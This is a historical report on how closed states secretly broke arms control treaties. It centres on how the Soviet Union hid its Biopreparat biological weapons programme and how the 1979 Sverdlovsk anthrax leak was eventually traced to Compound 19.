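# Covert treaty violations by closed states, from Biopreparat to Syria's chemical weapons

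## What did the treaties forbid, and how was compliance checked?

In arms control treaties, governments promise not to build, keep or use certain weapons. Between the 1970s and the 2020s, several governments made such promises and secretly broke them. The Soviet Union ran a biological weapons programme and built a forbidden radar, Iraq hid nuclear and other weapons programmes, North Korea enriched uranium, and Syria held back part of its chemical arsenal. All four were closed states, with no free press, independent courts or effective legislature, and neither outsiders nor most of their citizens could see what the government was doing. These cases raise the question of how far other governments can rely on promises from such states.

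The five treaties relevant here differ in how far they allowed other parties to check compliance. They range from one with no inspectors to one whose inspectors visit civilian factories.

The terms "dual-use" and "declaration" come up with nearly all of these treaties. Equipment or material is dual-use if it has both permitted civilian uses and forbidden military ones. A fermenter, for example, can grow a vaccine strain one month and anthrax the next. A declaration is a state's formal account of its relevant materials, sites and activities, which inspectors compare with what they find. The obvious way to cheat is to leave a site off the declaration, and a site left off is called an undeclared site.

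### From a ban on use to a ban on possession

The Geneva Protocol of 1925, the oldest of the five, bans the use of poison gas and "bacteriological methods of warfare" in war, but leaves governments free to develop, produce and stockpile both. Zanders (2025), in *The 1925 Geneva Protocol*, describes it as a contract under which the parties have a duty only to one another, and if one of them uses gas, its enemy may respond with gas. Many governments stated this right to retaliate in formal reservations when they joined. The Protocol also does not restrain a government that is fighting an insurgent group or a state that has not joined.

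The Geneva Protocol banned the use of chemical weapons but not stockpiling them, so Iraq violated it in the 1980s by firing them at Iranian troops, not by possessing them. The Protocol also has no provisions for checking compliance. The United Nations did not set up a mechanism for the Secretary-General to investigate allegations of use until 1987, late in the Iran-Iraq war.

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), which opened for signature on 10 April 1972 and entered into force on 26 March 1975, went much further. Its parties undertake "never in any circumstances" to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire biological weapons, which removes the right to reply in kind. The ban has no list of forbidden germs and no threshold quantity. The jurist Bakhtiyar Tuzmukhamedov explains in his introductory note to the convention (2021) that the test is whether the type and quantity of an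 agent have a peaceful justification, such as making vaccines. Because agents can be dual-use, the same flask of plague bacteria can be lawful or unlawful depending on its purpose, and an inspector who found it would still have to judge what it was for.

The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. Article V obliges the parties to consult one another about problems. Article VI lets a party complain to the UN Security Council, where the five permanent members, including the Soviet Union, could veto any investigation of themselves or their allies. This left each party responsible both for complying and for verifying compliance, according to a paper from the treaty's 1980 review conference quoted by Feakes (2023) in *Verification under the Biological Weapons Convention*.

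States have made little use of even these provisions. *Compliance & Enforcement in the Biological Weapons Regime* (2019), a study from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), reports that no state had yet asked the Council to investigate anything under the convention. States first formally used the consultation procedure in 1997, after Cuba accused the United States of spreading a crop pest over Cuban potato fields. Both governments said they were satisfied with how the consultation meeting went, but it reached no verdict on the accusation.

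### What happened to the British draft

The BWC began as a British proposal, tabled in Geneva on 10 July 1969 and reprinted in CBW Events' *July 2019 selections* (2019), part of a documentary chronology. The draft banned research aimed at producing weapons but included no routine inspection of laboratories or factories. A common account of the treaty's weakness is that the superpowers removed the means of checking compliance. Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, writes that American and Soviet negotiators deleted two British provisions, a ban on research and on-site verification. The draft supports the claim about research better than the claim about verification.

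What it contains is a complaints procedure with two routes:

- A state that believed an enemy had attacked it with germs could go to the UN Secretary-General, who would investigate without delay and report to the Security Council.
- A state that suspected another of secretly *producing* germ weapons had to go to the Security Council, and the Secretary-General would investigate only if the Council asked him to.

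The draft gave nobody the right to enter a suspect plant. An investigation of an attack might well have taken experts to the site, though, and perhaps Leitenberg's phrase means only that.

Britain had deliberately left inspection out of its draft treaty. In the British parliamentary record (Hansard, *Geneva Disarmament Committee Draft Treaty*), the minister George Thomson explains that inspection of biological installations would have to be so intrusive that many states would refuse it, and that even then it would not guarantee that no one was producing agents in secret. Fred Mulley, who presented the draft in Geneva, told the negotiators that agents for hostile use were generally indistinguishable from those needed for medicine, and that a militarily significant quantity could come from "a building the size of a small house or large garage".

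The main provisions dropped from the British version in 1971 were the express ban on use and the Secretary-General's role in complaints about use. The final text stems from a Soviet redraft of March that year, and the United States and the Soviet Union tabled identical drafts on 5 August. British negotiators spent the year trying to get the question of use back into the text and partly succeeded. In November, according to Hansard (1971), the minister Joseph Godber told the House of Commons how the final text differed from the British version and defended it as the best compromise available.

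The superpowers' reasons for wanting the change are less clear. UNIDIR notes that it meant any investigation could be vetoed. That fits Moscow's resistance to foreign inspectors of any kind until the mid-1980s, but it doesn't prove a motive.

The lost clauses also probably would not have exposed the Soviet programme. Because that programme developed and stockpiled weapons, a complaint about it would still have gone to the Security Council under the British draft, and the Soviet Union would have vetoed it. The ban on research would have made more of the programme illegal from the start, but would not have given anyone a way to detect it.

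After the Cold War, states tried again to add verification to the BWC. Revill, Borrie and Lennane (2022), in *Back to the Future for Verification in the Biological Disarmament Regime?*, trace the attempt from 1991, when the parties set up a group of experts that later assessed 21 possible verification measures. Negotiators then met for 24 sessions between 1995 and 2001 and produced a draft protocol with more than 1,000 pairs of square brackets around disputed wording. The chairman's compromise text provided for declarations, visits and investigations. The United States rejected it in 2001 as ineffective. American officials also worried that it would expose biodefence secrets, and US drug and biotechnology companies feared it would expose commercial secrets. The talks collapsed, leaving the convention without inspectors.

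### Satellites, nuclear accounts and short-notice inspections

Within seven weeks of the BWC's opening for signature, the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty with a quite different approach to checking compliance. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 26 May 1972 limited defences against long-range missiles, on the reasoning that neither side would feel pressed to keep building more missiles if both knew that existing ones could get through. The *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics*, as reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, forbids each party to build a defence of its whole territory. Each party could defend two areas, later cut to one, with no more than 100 interceptor missiles at each. The treaty also restricted where the parties could place early-warning radars.

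The treaty required no on-site inspections and relied instead on national technical means, a state's own remote monitoring tools, such as satellites and signals interception. Article XII forbade each side to interfere with the other's tools or deliberately hide things from them. Garwin and Sagdeev, an American and a Soviet physicist who wrote together on verification, credit the treaty with setting a precedent by openly accepting this kind of monitoring and banning interference with it. A joint body, the Standing Consultative Commission, dealt with questions and ambiguities.

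Satellite monitoring works for large objects that stand outdoors for years. A missile field or a radar the size of an office block is hard to hide from a satellite, but a fermenter under a roof can't be seen from orbit. This partly explains why the same two governments accepted monitoring for one treaty and left the other with none.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, lies between these arrangements. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. Every other party promises not to make or acquire nuclear weapons and accepts safeguards, under which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) accounts for and inspects its nuclear material. The state reports how much uranium and plutonium it holds at each facility. Inspectors check the books and take their own measurements to work out whether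 any is missing. They also leave seals and cameras so that nobody can move material unnoticed between visits. UNIDIR notes that this kind of accounting does not work for biological agents, because organisms reproduce and a stock can regrow from almost nothing.

Before 1991, IAEA inspectors in practice examined only what a state had declared. The agency had the right to request a special inspection elsewhere, but it did not use that right to search for hidden plants. A government that diverted plutonium from a declared reactor therefore ran a real risk of discovery, much higher than if it had built separate facilities in secret. Iraq built such secret facilities, and their discovery led the IAEA to seek wider powers during the 1990s.

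The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), the most demanding of the five treaties, opened for signature in 1993 and took effect in 1997. It bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons and requires parties to destroy any they have. Like parties to the BWC, they promise "never under any circumstances" to do what the treaty bans, which rules out the Geneva Protocol's exceptions for retaliation and for wars against insurgents. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, checks compliance. Each party must declare its weapons, its former weapons plants and certain civilian chemical factories, and inspectors visit these routinely.

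The CWC also tries to deal with undeclared sites through challenge inspections, in which one party asks the OPCW to send inspectors at short notice to any place in another party's territory. The accused state may cover sensitive equipment but may not refuse the inspection. Only a three-quarters vote of the OPCW's executive council can stop it.

No government made such a request in the convention's first 25 years. A likely reason is that if inspectors find an empty building, the accuser has insulted another state and may have exposed an intelligence source.

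| State | Commitment | Means of checking | Alleged breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | BWC | Consultation, or a complaint to the Security Council, subject to veto | A large offensive biological weapons programme |
| Soviet Union | ABM Treaty | National technical means; Standing Consultative Commission | An early-warning radar in the interior of the country |
| Iraq | NPT and its safeguards agreement | IAEA inspection of declared material | Secret uranium enrichment and work on a bomb |
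| Iraq | Security Council resolution 687 (1991) | UN and IAEA inspectors, with access to undeclared sites | False declarations and hidden weapons programmes |
| North Korea | NPT and its safeguards agreement | IAEA inspection | Undeclared plutonium, and later undeclared enrichment |
| North Korea | Agreed Framework with the United States (1994) | IAEA monitoring of frozen facilities | Secret uranium enrichment |
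| Syria | CWC and Security Council resolution 2118 (both 2013) | Declarations and OPCW inspection | An incomplete declaration, and use of chemical weapons after joining |

### Treaties, safeguards agreements and political agreements

The commitments in the table differ in legal weight, but people who say that a state "cheated" often treat them as the same. A treaty is binding in international law, so a party to the BWC that makes germ weapons violates it from the first day, whether or not anyone finds out.

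A safeguards agreement is a separate contract that the NPT requires a state to conclude with the IAEA. The state can breach it by failing to report required material or facilities, even if it is not close to building a bomb. A breach of safeguards is therefore far easier to establish than a breach of the NPT's central promise. Inspectors can show that plutonium is missing from the accounts, but they usually need documents, witnesses or the weapon itself to show that a government meant to build a weapon with it. When the IAEA's governing board finds that a state has not complied, it reports the matter to the Security Council.

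A political agreement is a public promise that governments take seriously but that has no legal force. One example is the Agreed Framework, in which North Korea froze its reactors in return for energy and other benefits. If one side breaks such an agreement, the other side's remedy is to stop keeping its own half. UNIDIR also counts the BWC's confidence-building measures as political agreements. The parties agreed in 1986 to these yearly exchanges of information about laboratories and defence research.

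The two Security Council resolutions differ from the treaties because the Council can bind a state that never volunteered to be bound, as it did with Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War.

One secret act can fall under several of these headings, and an accuser has to prove something different for each. An enrichment plant that North Korea built while the Agreed Framework was in force could breach the political bargain merely by existing. It would break the safeguards agreement if the government owed the IAEA a report on it and sent none. It would violate the NPT's ban on making nuclear weapons only if it served a weapons programme.

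## How did the Soviet Union hide a biological weapons programme?

The Soviet Union had been developing biological weapons for more than forty years when it signed the BWC in April 1972. The programme began with a secret decree in 1928, and after the Second World War the defence ministry ran it from institutes in Kirov, Sverdlovsk and Zagorsk. This work did not break the Geneva Protocol, which banned only the use of biological weapons. But while Soviet diplomats were negotiating the new treaty, Soviet leaders were moving towards a huge expansion of the programme, which they then kept secret for nearly two decades.

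Most of what outsiders know about how the Soviet Union hid its programme comes from *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012), a history of almost 900 pages by Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas. Over about ten years they interviewed roughly a dozen scientists from the programme and dozens of other people, according to the Federation of American Scientists' review of the book, *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. They had few other sources, because the Russian archives are closed and Russian law makes it a crime to reveal anything about the programme. In *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, Zilinskas (2016) points out that the scientists knew their own laboratories well, but even the managers among them lacked the clearances to learn how the leadership reached its decisions. The evidence is therefore much stronger on how the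 programme worked than on why Moscow wanted it.

### The decision to expand

By the late 1960s the programme had stalled. Igor Domaradskij, a scientist who later worked in its civilian branch, recalled that the military command had considered closing the programme. Zilinskas suggests that it stalled because most senior officers thought nuclear weapons had made biological ones unnecessary, and because Soviet biology was still recovering from Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist whose rejection of genetics had been official doctrine until 1964.

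Two men did most to revive the programme. Yuri Ovchinnikov was a gifted biochemist with good contacts in the West, where laboratories were moving towards genetic engineering. He became a full member of the Academy of Sciences in 1970, at about 36, and soon afterwards one of only two scientific advisers to the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee. Colonel-General Yefim Smirnov, a military doctor, headed the General Staff directorate responsible for biological weapons. In 1970 or early 1971 Ovchinnikov reportedly sent the party's Central Committee a memorandum urging it to apply the new biology to weapons, modelled on a physicist's earlier appeal to Stalin for an atomic programme. The evidence for this is second-hand. Vladimir Pasechnik, an institute director who defected in 1989, had never read the memorandum and knew of its contents from friends at the Academy.

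Leitenberg dates the Central Committee's approval to the very end of 1971. Zilinskas places the decision between 1969 and 1971, and mentions a top-secret 1971 edict that gave priority to military biotechnology and ordered the creation of an organisation called Biopreparat. If Leitenberg's date is right, the approval came less than five months after the Soviet and American delegations submitted identical drafts of the BWC, and just over three months before the treaty was signed.

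Another decree followed in 1973, and an administrative order formally established Biopreparat in April 1974. A separate edict that year promoted biotechnology in medicine, agriculture and industry. This was a genuine civilian policy, and it helped conceal the military work by creating a great deal of similar-looking activity.

Zilinskas believes the Soviet Union was already violating the Biological Weapons Convention when it signed in 1972. Leitenberg uses the safer date of March 1975, when the convention entered into force. By then Biopreparat had existed for almost a year, and the Soviet government had said when it ratified the convention that it had no biological weapons.

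### Biopreparat and the older institutes

Officially, Biopreparat made medicines and other biological products under the civilian administration that ran the microbiological industry. In practice it answered to the 15th Directorate of the General Staff, Smirnov's department, and its first director was a general. The Military-Industrial Commission, the government body that oversaw weapons development, also supervised the work. Leitenberg and Zilinskas concluded that the commission's support was crucial to the programme's survival.

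| Body | Official purpose | Part in the weapons programme |
|---|---|---|
| Defence ministry institutes | Military medicine and hygiene | Weapons development and production, from before the treaty |
| Biopreparat | Civilian medicines and biotechnology | Research using genetic engineering; plants held ready for war |
| Academy of Sciences | Basic research | Scientific support from several institutes; lobbying by senior members |
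| Ministry of Agriculture | Veterinary and crop science | Weapons against livestock and crops |
| Ministry of Health | Public health | Supporting research |

The Academy's role is partly on the public record. The present director of the institute that Ovchinnikov once led said in an interview that five Academy institutes, including his own, carried out the secret decrees. He praised the effort and described it as work on the country's "biosecurity".

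Biopreparat was supposed to supply the military institutes with better weapons, not replace them, but its progress was slow. Leitenberg reports that by 1990 the Soviet Union had tested 13 biological agents with their delivery systems, but its stockpile still consisted of older, genetically unmodified strains.

Estimates of the programme's size differ, partly because they count different things. Leitenberg gives 40 to 50 facilities for all the ministries together, plus a large test site on an island in the Aral Sea. Anthony Rimmington's *The Soviet Union's Invisible Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2021) gives at least 40 for Biopreparat alone by 1988, in 15 cities, and puts its staff at 30,000 to 40,000. Some estimates for the whole programme are as high as 65,000 people. But by 1988 Biopreparat also controlled the country's production of vaccines and antibiotics, so its staff included many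 people who made ordinary medicines, and nobody has published a reliable count of those who worked on weapons.

The boldest claims about what the programme could do come from Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's first deputy director from 1988 to 1992, in his memoir *Biohazard* (1999). He had better access than almost any other witness, but other evidence does not always support him. For instance, he describes plans to put germs on intercontinental missiles, but the 2012 history, as the Federation of American Scientists quotes it, concludes that the Soviet Union never completed or tested such a system. His production figures therefore need a second source.

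### Layers of cover

Soviet officials used the word "legend" for a false but plausible civilian explanation of a forbidden activity. Biopreparat's legend was convincing because the country already had a large industry that used microbes to make drugs, dietary supplements and protein, so a new organisation with fermenters and thousands of microbiologists did not look out of place. About 15 per cent of the work at Biopreparat's institutes was civilian, and neighbours and junior staff could see it.

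The Soviet Union was hiding weapons plants in this way before the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) existed. In 1957 and 1958 the government ordered new factories at Berdsk and Omutninsk that would make civilian products in peacetime and could switch to biological weapons in a war. Biopreparat took over both in 1974. Rimmington argues, with some justification, that Western historians have underrated this earlier period. The planners of the 1950s were hiding military production from foreign intelligence, as there was not yet a biological treaty to evade. By the time of the BWC, Moscow already had suitable factories and people who knew how to run them.

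Inside the institutes, what employees learned depended on their clearance:

- Most staff, and the people of the surrounding town, heard the open legend, that the institute did civilian research.
- Employees who could see for themselves that colleagues were handling dangerous germs heard a closed legend, that the institute was developing defences against biological attack. The BWC permits defensive work, so this would have been legal had it been true.
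- A small number with what officials called F clearance knew that the purpose was to make weapons. At Vector, a virus institute in Siberia with a staff of 4,200, about 30 people had this clearance.

It's hard to know how many of the others believed what they heard. Domaradskij thought that even a novice must have understood what the work was for, and former weapons scientists have an obvious reason to say now that they did not know. It is easier to believe that they did not know the law. Scientists at the defence ministry's institutes learned about the BWC from their superiors, but those at Biopreparat say nobody told them about it. The party newspaper, *Pravda*, reported that the convention had entered into force without printing the article that contains the ban.

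The Soviet Union also restricted knowledge of the programme within its own government. According to Zilinskas, the biological programme had a higher classification than the nuclear one because it was about to become illegal. He notes that the researcher John Hines and his colleagues interviewed former senior Soviet planners about military strategy between 1990 and 1993, and that the two resulting volumes do not contain the word "biological". Some of those planners may have been keeping quiet, but many had probably never heard of the programme. Institutes used post office box numbers as addresses, and two KGB departments in each one controlled its documents and its communications with the outside. The leadership used the name "Special Problems" for the subject even in its own papers.

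The sites were closed to outsiders. The Sverdlovsk institute lay within a military compound. The Soviets held open-air tests on an island in the Aral Sea that was remote enough to keep onlookers away, and almost all other work took place indoors.

### Stepnogorsk and the reserve plants

A stockpile of germ weapons is strong evidence of a violation. The Soviet Union kept some stocks, but for a major war it relied on what planners called mobilisation capacity, meaning plants that could start making weapons when ordered. Leitenberg counts at least seven or eight such plants and estimates that together they could have begun producing thousands of tons of biological agents within a year of the order.

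The best-known site is Stepnogorsk, in northern Kazakhstan. It became important because anthrax spores escaped from the military plant at Sverdlovsk in 1979, and the authorities then closed that plant and moved its production work to Stepnogorsk. The move took the work from an army compound to a nominally civilian one, which belonged to Biopreparat and had a name typical of Soviet factories, the Progress Scientific and Production Base. Alibek ran it for part of the 1980s.

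Leitenberg and Zilinskas's history estimates that Stepnogorsk could have made about 300 tonnes of weapons-grade anthrax in a ten-month production cycle. This is an estimate of the plant's wartime capacity, not its actual output. *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) likewise describes the plant as ready to make tons of anthrax if Moscow gave the order.

A plant that can start making weapons in a crisis is easier to hide than a stockpile. At other times it may hold no weapons at all, and an idle factory full of dual-use equipment is harder to call a violation. An inspector visiting Stepnogorsk while it was idle would probably have needed documents or an employee willing to talk to prove what the plant was for.

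The disguise was less convincing to anyone who got inside the plants. Berdsk, Omutninsk and a third plant, Pokrov, had production halls built to withstand attack and rooms laid out for filling weapons, neither of which a maker of vaccines or animal feed needs.

### Did Moscow believe that Washington was cheating?

KGB officers regularly told scientists in the secret laboratories that the United States was still developing biological weapons and that the Soviet Union therefore had to do the same. All the former scientists whom Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed had attended such briefings, and some had found them crude. President Nixon had in fact ended the American programme in November 1969, and the US government destroyed its stocks over the following years. In August 1972 it showed former weapons buildings to a Soviet delegation under the health minister, Boris Petrovsky, who complained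 that the visit was superficial.

Zilinskas argues that the highest intelligence officials probably knew the American programme had ended, but would not necessarily have told anyone lower down. Soviet military intelligence often exaggerated American strength, which helped generals to get money for new weapons. Some of the evidence was real. The former intelligence analyst Raymond Garthoff traced a reference to a secret decree of August 1967 that reviewed what Moscow knew of American chemical and biological weapons and called for matching preparations. The United States did have such weapons at the time. In 1970 an American army journal ran a lead article on weapons that would harm only certain ethnic groups. Soviet officers were used to a press in which publication meant official approval, and could easily have taken the article for a statement of policy.

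The US government made matters worse with a deception operation that Leitenberg and Zilinskas call "a horrendous mistake by the United States". From 1965 the FBI and the US Army fed Soviet intelligence false information about American chemical and biological research. After Nixon's announcement they used a double agent to tell Soviet intelligence that the United States was secretly continuing its offensive biological programme. The National Security Council and the CIA found out only in early 1971, and the operation ended by the middle of that year.

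How much the FBI's deception mattered is uncertain, and the two historians have not always described its effect the same way. Their book, as summarised by the Federation of American Scientists, says the operation may have strengthened an existing Soviet belief that the United States had never stopped its own programme. Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) reports a stronger claim from the same book, that Soviet officials at the very least seem to have increased production of an anthrax weapon because they wrongly thought the United States was doing so. In 2014 Leitenberg told Congress that the deception had not affected the decision to violate the treaty. These statements can be reconciled, because a false belief might enlarge one part of a programme without being the reason the programme existed, and the belief did not have to come from the FBI's messages.

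Leitenberg's reasons for dismissing the operation are weaker than his conclusion. He found no mention of it in Central Committee papers, but those he saw date from 1986 to 1992, at least fourteen years after the decision. He also relies on interviews with former officials and scientists, few of whom can have been close to the leadership in 1971. The false messages could have had some influence, because they were reaching Moscow while Ovchinnikov was lobbying, but nobody has produced a document or a witness to show that they changed anyone's mind. Their most likely effect was to help people who already wanted the programme.

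### Scientists, generals and a low risk of exposure

Ovchinnikov wanted money for molecular biology, in which Soviet science lagged badly. He reportedly said that the Central Committee would never pay for new medicines, "But offer one weapon and you'll get full support," though Zilinskas concedes that the quotation may be apocryphal. Several former scientists told Zilinskas and Leitenberg that Ovchinnikov had no personal interest in germ warfare and used it to win influence and funds. Nearly all of them considered him the most important figure in getting the programme approved, but they were biologists and may have overrated a fellow biologist's part in what was ultimately a military decision.

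The military had its own motives. In the early 1970s the General Staff thought the United States was ahead in strategic weapons and was inclined to copy any new American technology. It also feared China, whose troops had clashed with Soviet forces on the border in 1969. Many of the scientists whom Leitenberg and Zilinskas questioned believed the weapons were meant for use against China. Zilinskas also suggests that contagious diseases could have been intended for Americans who survived a nuclear war. The programme's advocates may have argued for it that way, but this purpose doesn't fit the weapons that the Soviet Union later built. Leitenberg found that these were bombs and spray systems for aircraft, which could not reach the continental United States apart from Alaska. The programme lasted twenty years and cost an enormous amount, but it remains unclear what the military planned to do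 with the weapons.

A weapon cannot deter an enemy who doesn't know about it, and Zilinskas points out that Moscow gave up any deterrent value by hiding the programme. This counts against the claim that the programme was mainly a response to a feared American one. A government worried about an American germ attack would have had good reason to let Washington know that it could reply in kind. Hidden weapons make more sense for a government that hopes to surprise its enemy, or for one in which the officials running a programme want it to continue.

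The high chance of keeping the programme secret clearly contributed to the Soviet decision, and Zilinskas lists it among six factors. With no inspectors to face, Moscow could sign the BWC and enjoy the credit at little risk. But every other party faced equally weak checks, including the United States, which had given up its biological weapons before the treaty existed, so the low risk doesn't explain why the Soviet Union wanted the weapons. The reasons more probably came from the ambitions of a few scientists and of Smirnov's directorate, in a system where almost nobody could object.

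### Who in the leadership knew?

Brezhnev took little interest in military detail and left most decisions about weapons to the defence ministry. Zilinskas infers that the General Staff decided what the programme would contain and the leadership approved it. Once officials understood that Brezhnev favoured a course, they used the phrase "there is an opinion" and carried it out without asking questions, and no parliament or newspaper could question them.

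The record is better for the 1980s because Vitaly Katayev, who dealt with arms control and the defence industry on the Central Committee staff, kept thousands of pages of working papers. They are now at the Hoover Institution. The Online Archive of California's *Register of the Vitalii Leonidovich Kataev papers* lists extensive material on the elimination of chemical and biological weapons, alongside files on missile talks and conventional forces. Because the papers come from arms control work, they are more useful for understanding how officials handled foreign questions than why Brezhnev's government had expanded the programme.

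By November 1986 the Politburo was discussing the "Special Problems" because negotiations on a different treaty, covering chemical weapons, had raised the prospect of foreign inspectors on Soviet soil. According to Leitenberg, the proposals were to destroy the stockpiles and keep the rest of the programme, but destruction seems to have begun only late in 1989. The stockpiles were the most dangerous thing for inspectors to find, and the Soviet Union could do without them as long as it kept the plants.

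Hoffman uses the papers to show that several senior officials knowingly took part in the concealment, among them the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, the defence minister, Dmitri Yazov, and Lev Zaikov, the Politburo member in charge of the arms industry. They sometimes disagreed about how much to admit. In January 1990 the foreign ministry sent 15 people a draft proposing a limited exchange of information with the United States. Yazov objected that this would contradict all the Soviet Union's statements that it had never had biological weapons. The next day a deputy foreign minister, Viktor Karpov, withdrew the wording. Two Central Committee staff members, one of them Katayev, complained that Karpov had no right to disclose such information.

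Officials also misled one another. On 15 May 1990, a day after the American and British ambassadors had protested about the programme, Zaikov sent Mikhail Gorbachev a letter about its history. Hoffman considers the letter highly selective and takes it as evidence that officials were lying even to their own president. Leitenberg also writes that military officers habitually lied to Gorbachev and the Politburo.

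Sources disagree about when Gorbachev learned of the programme. Hoffman regards his role before Zaikov's letter as unclear. Alibek claims that Gorbachev had personally signed decrees to speed up the work. Leitenberg says that the Politburo papers prove with "absolute certainty" that Gorbachev knew of an illegal offensive programme while denying it to Western leaders, but Zaikov's letter alone would establish that for the denials after May 1990. The discussions of November 1986 suggest that he knew earlier. He led the Politburo, and it is hard to see how he could have missed a plan to destroy weapons that his country claimed not to have.

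## How was the Soviet biological programme exposed?

When the Politburo discussed the "Special Problems" in November 1986, the United States had been accusing the Soviet Union of breaking the BWC for more than six years. Much of the American case rested on an anthrax epidemic that killed dozens of people in Sverdlovsk in April and May 1979. The defence ministry had one of its biological institutes in Sverdlovsk, a city of 1.2 million about 1,400 kilometres east of Moscow. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some eminent Western scientists believed them.

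### Rumours from Sverdlovsk

News of the outbreak reached the West slowly. *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001) traces the first published report to October 1979, when an émigré newspaper in Frankfurt printed a vague item about a germ accident. A CIA report that month treated a weapons accident as only one possible explanation. In early 1980 the newspaper reported an explosion at a military installation near Sverdlovsk and about a thousand deaths.

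After émigrés supplied a place and a date, American analysts went back to satellite pictures and intercepted signals from the previous spring. The pictures showed roadblocks and decontamination trucks around a military site called Compound 19, which nobody had recognised as the aftermath of an accident. The analysts also found signs that the defence minister had visited the city.

In March 1980 the American embassy in Moscow asked what had happened. The foreign ministry replied within days that livestock had caught anthrax naturally and that people had eaten meat sold in breach of veterinary rules. The analysts in Washington did not believe it. They thought spores had escaped into the air, but they could not see how one cloud could kill people over nearly two months, so they supposed the later victims had eaten meat from contaminated cattle.

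### Why the meat story was believable

Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had long campaigned for a ban on biological weapons, reviewed the classified evidence for the CIA in 1980 and was not convinced. Most of it came second-hand from Soviet doctors. An American scientist who had worked in Sverdlovsk from mid-April to mid-May 1979 had noticed nothing unusual. The US government was also accusing Soviet allies of spraying a toxin, "yellow rain", in Southeast Asia, and Meselson helped show that the government could not substantiate the charge.

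Meselson heard the Soviet account in detail in Moscow in August 1986, from four doctors who had dealt with the outbreak, and in April 1988 Soviet doctors gave lectures in three American cities. *The Biological Weapons Convention and the Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson 1988) sets out their account. They counted 96 cases, 79 intestinal and 17 of the skin, and 64 deaths. They traced the source to a single 29-ton batch of bone meal from a plant that had not sterilised it properly. They said farmers had fed the meal to their animals and sold the meat privately, some of it at a ceramics factory where almost a third of the people with intestinal anthrax worked. The doctors also showed autopsy photographs of bleeding lesions in the victims' intestines.

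Anthrax was common among livestock in the region, which had 35 recorded outbreaks between 1956 and 1968. Soviet medical literature also described the deaths of 27 people in Yaroslavl in 1927, probably from eating infected sausage. Meselson judged the doctors' account plausible and consistent with earlier outbreaks. Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel-winning biologist who went to Moscow in 1986, wrote in a memo that the account was "very likely to be true", according to a New York Times report reprinted by the NZ Herald.

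The cover story was hard to refute because parts of it were true. Animals south of the city had died of anthrax, and officials had put up posters warning against uninspected meat and confiscated it at vehicle checkpoints. Viktor Romanenko, who worked for the city's epidemiological service, told the newspaper much later that he and his colleagues had understood at once that the disease came from a single airborne release. They still spent months seizing and testing meat. KGB officers took the medical records and made at least one survivor sign a promise to say nothing for 25 years.

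### Tissue from 42 victims

The KGB did not get all the evidence. Two pathologists in the city, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, had kept tissue from 42 victims in paraffin blocks, The Independent reported when their findings came out.

In *Pathology of inhalational anthrax in 42 cases from the Sverdlovsk outbreak*, Abramova, Grinberg and colleagues (1993) consistently found bleeding and dead tissue in the chest lymph nodes, which is diagnostic of inhaled anthrax. They also explained the photographs from 1988. Of the 42 cases, 39 had bleeding lesions in the digestive tract, but the team attributed these to bacteria that had spread there through the blood. The lymph nodes that serve the intestines were inflamed in only nine cases.

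The Soviet doctors could therefore have shown genuine photographs to support a false diagnosis. Olga Yampolskaya, who co-wrote the paper, had been one of the four doctors who met Meselson in Moscow. It is unclear whether the others knew the diagnosis was wrong, though people in Romanenko's position evidently did.

### Where the victims were on 2 April

The pathology showed that people had breathed in the spores, but not where the spores came from. Meselson took a team to the city in June 1992 and returned in August 1993. Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994), in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, describe how they worked without the hospital records. They used:

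- a government list of 68 people who had died, compiled from KGB records so that the state could compensate their families;
- interviews with relatives and friends of 43 people on the list, and with nine survivors or their relatives, about where each patient had lived and worked;
- gravestones in the part of a cemetery set aside for anthrax victims;
- the pathologists' notes, several hospital lists and the full case histories of five survivors.

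From these they compiled 77 cases, 66 of them fatal. They knew the home and workplace of 66 patients (the equal numbers are a coincidence) and mapped where each had probably been during the day in the first week of April. Fifty-seven had probably been in a narrow zone about four kilometres long, from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city. Another three worked elsewhere but lived in the zone, bringing the total to 60 out of 66. Three of the remaining six had jobs that could have taken them there, such as driving a truck.

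The cases of five army reservists, together with weather records, date the release to Monday 2 April. The reservists lived and worked outside the affected part of the city, but had attended daytime classes that began that day at a base next to Compound 19. The first patient fell ill on 4 April. Between those two dates, according to records from the city's airport, the wind blew along the line of the affected zone only on the Monday, from about four in the morning until seven in the evening. For the rest of April, it came from that direction in fewer than 2 per cent of the readings.

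Livestock died farther along the same line, in six villages downwind and up to 50 kilometres from Compound 19, with the first confirmed losses on 5 April. Meselson and colleagues also calculated how a cloud of fine particles would have spread in the weather on the suspected day of release, and the result was long and narrow, like the zone of cases. Contaminated meat was very unlikely to have caused cases along a strip that led away from a military laboratory and matched the wind on a single day.

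The study corrected the American analysts too. The most common delay between exposure and illness was nine or ten days, and the longest in a fatal case was 43 days. Spores can survive in the lungs for weeks, so a single release could explain deaths in late April and May without infected cattle as a second source.

### What was Compound 19 doing?

The map showed where the anthrax came from, but Meselson and colleagues said they did not know what work had been done at the compound. The Biological Weapons Convention allows work on vaccines, which officials at the site claimed to have been doing in 1979. A small leak would fit vaccine work better than a large one.

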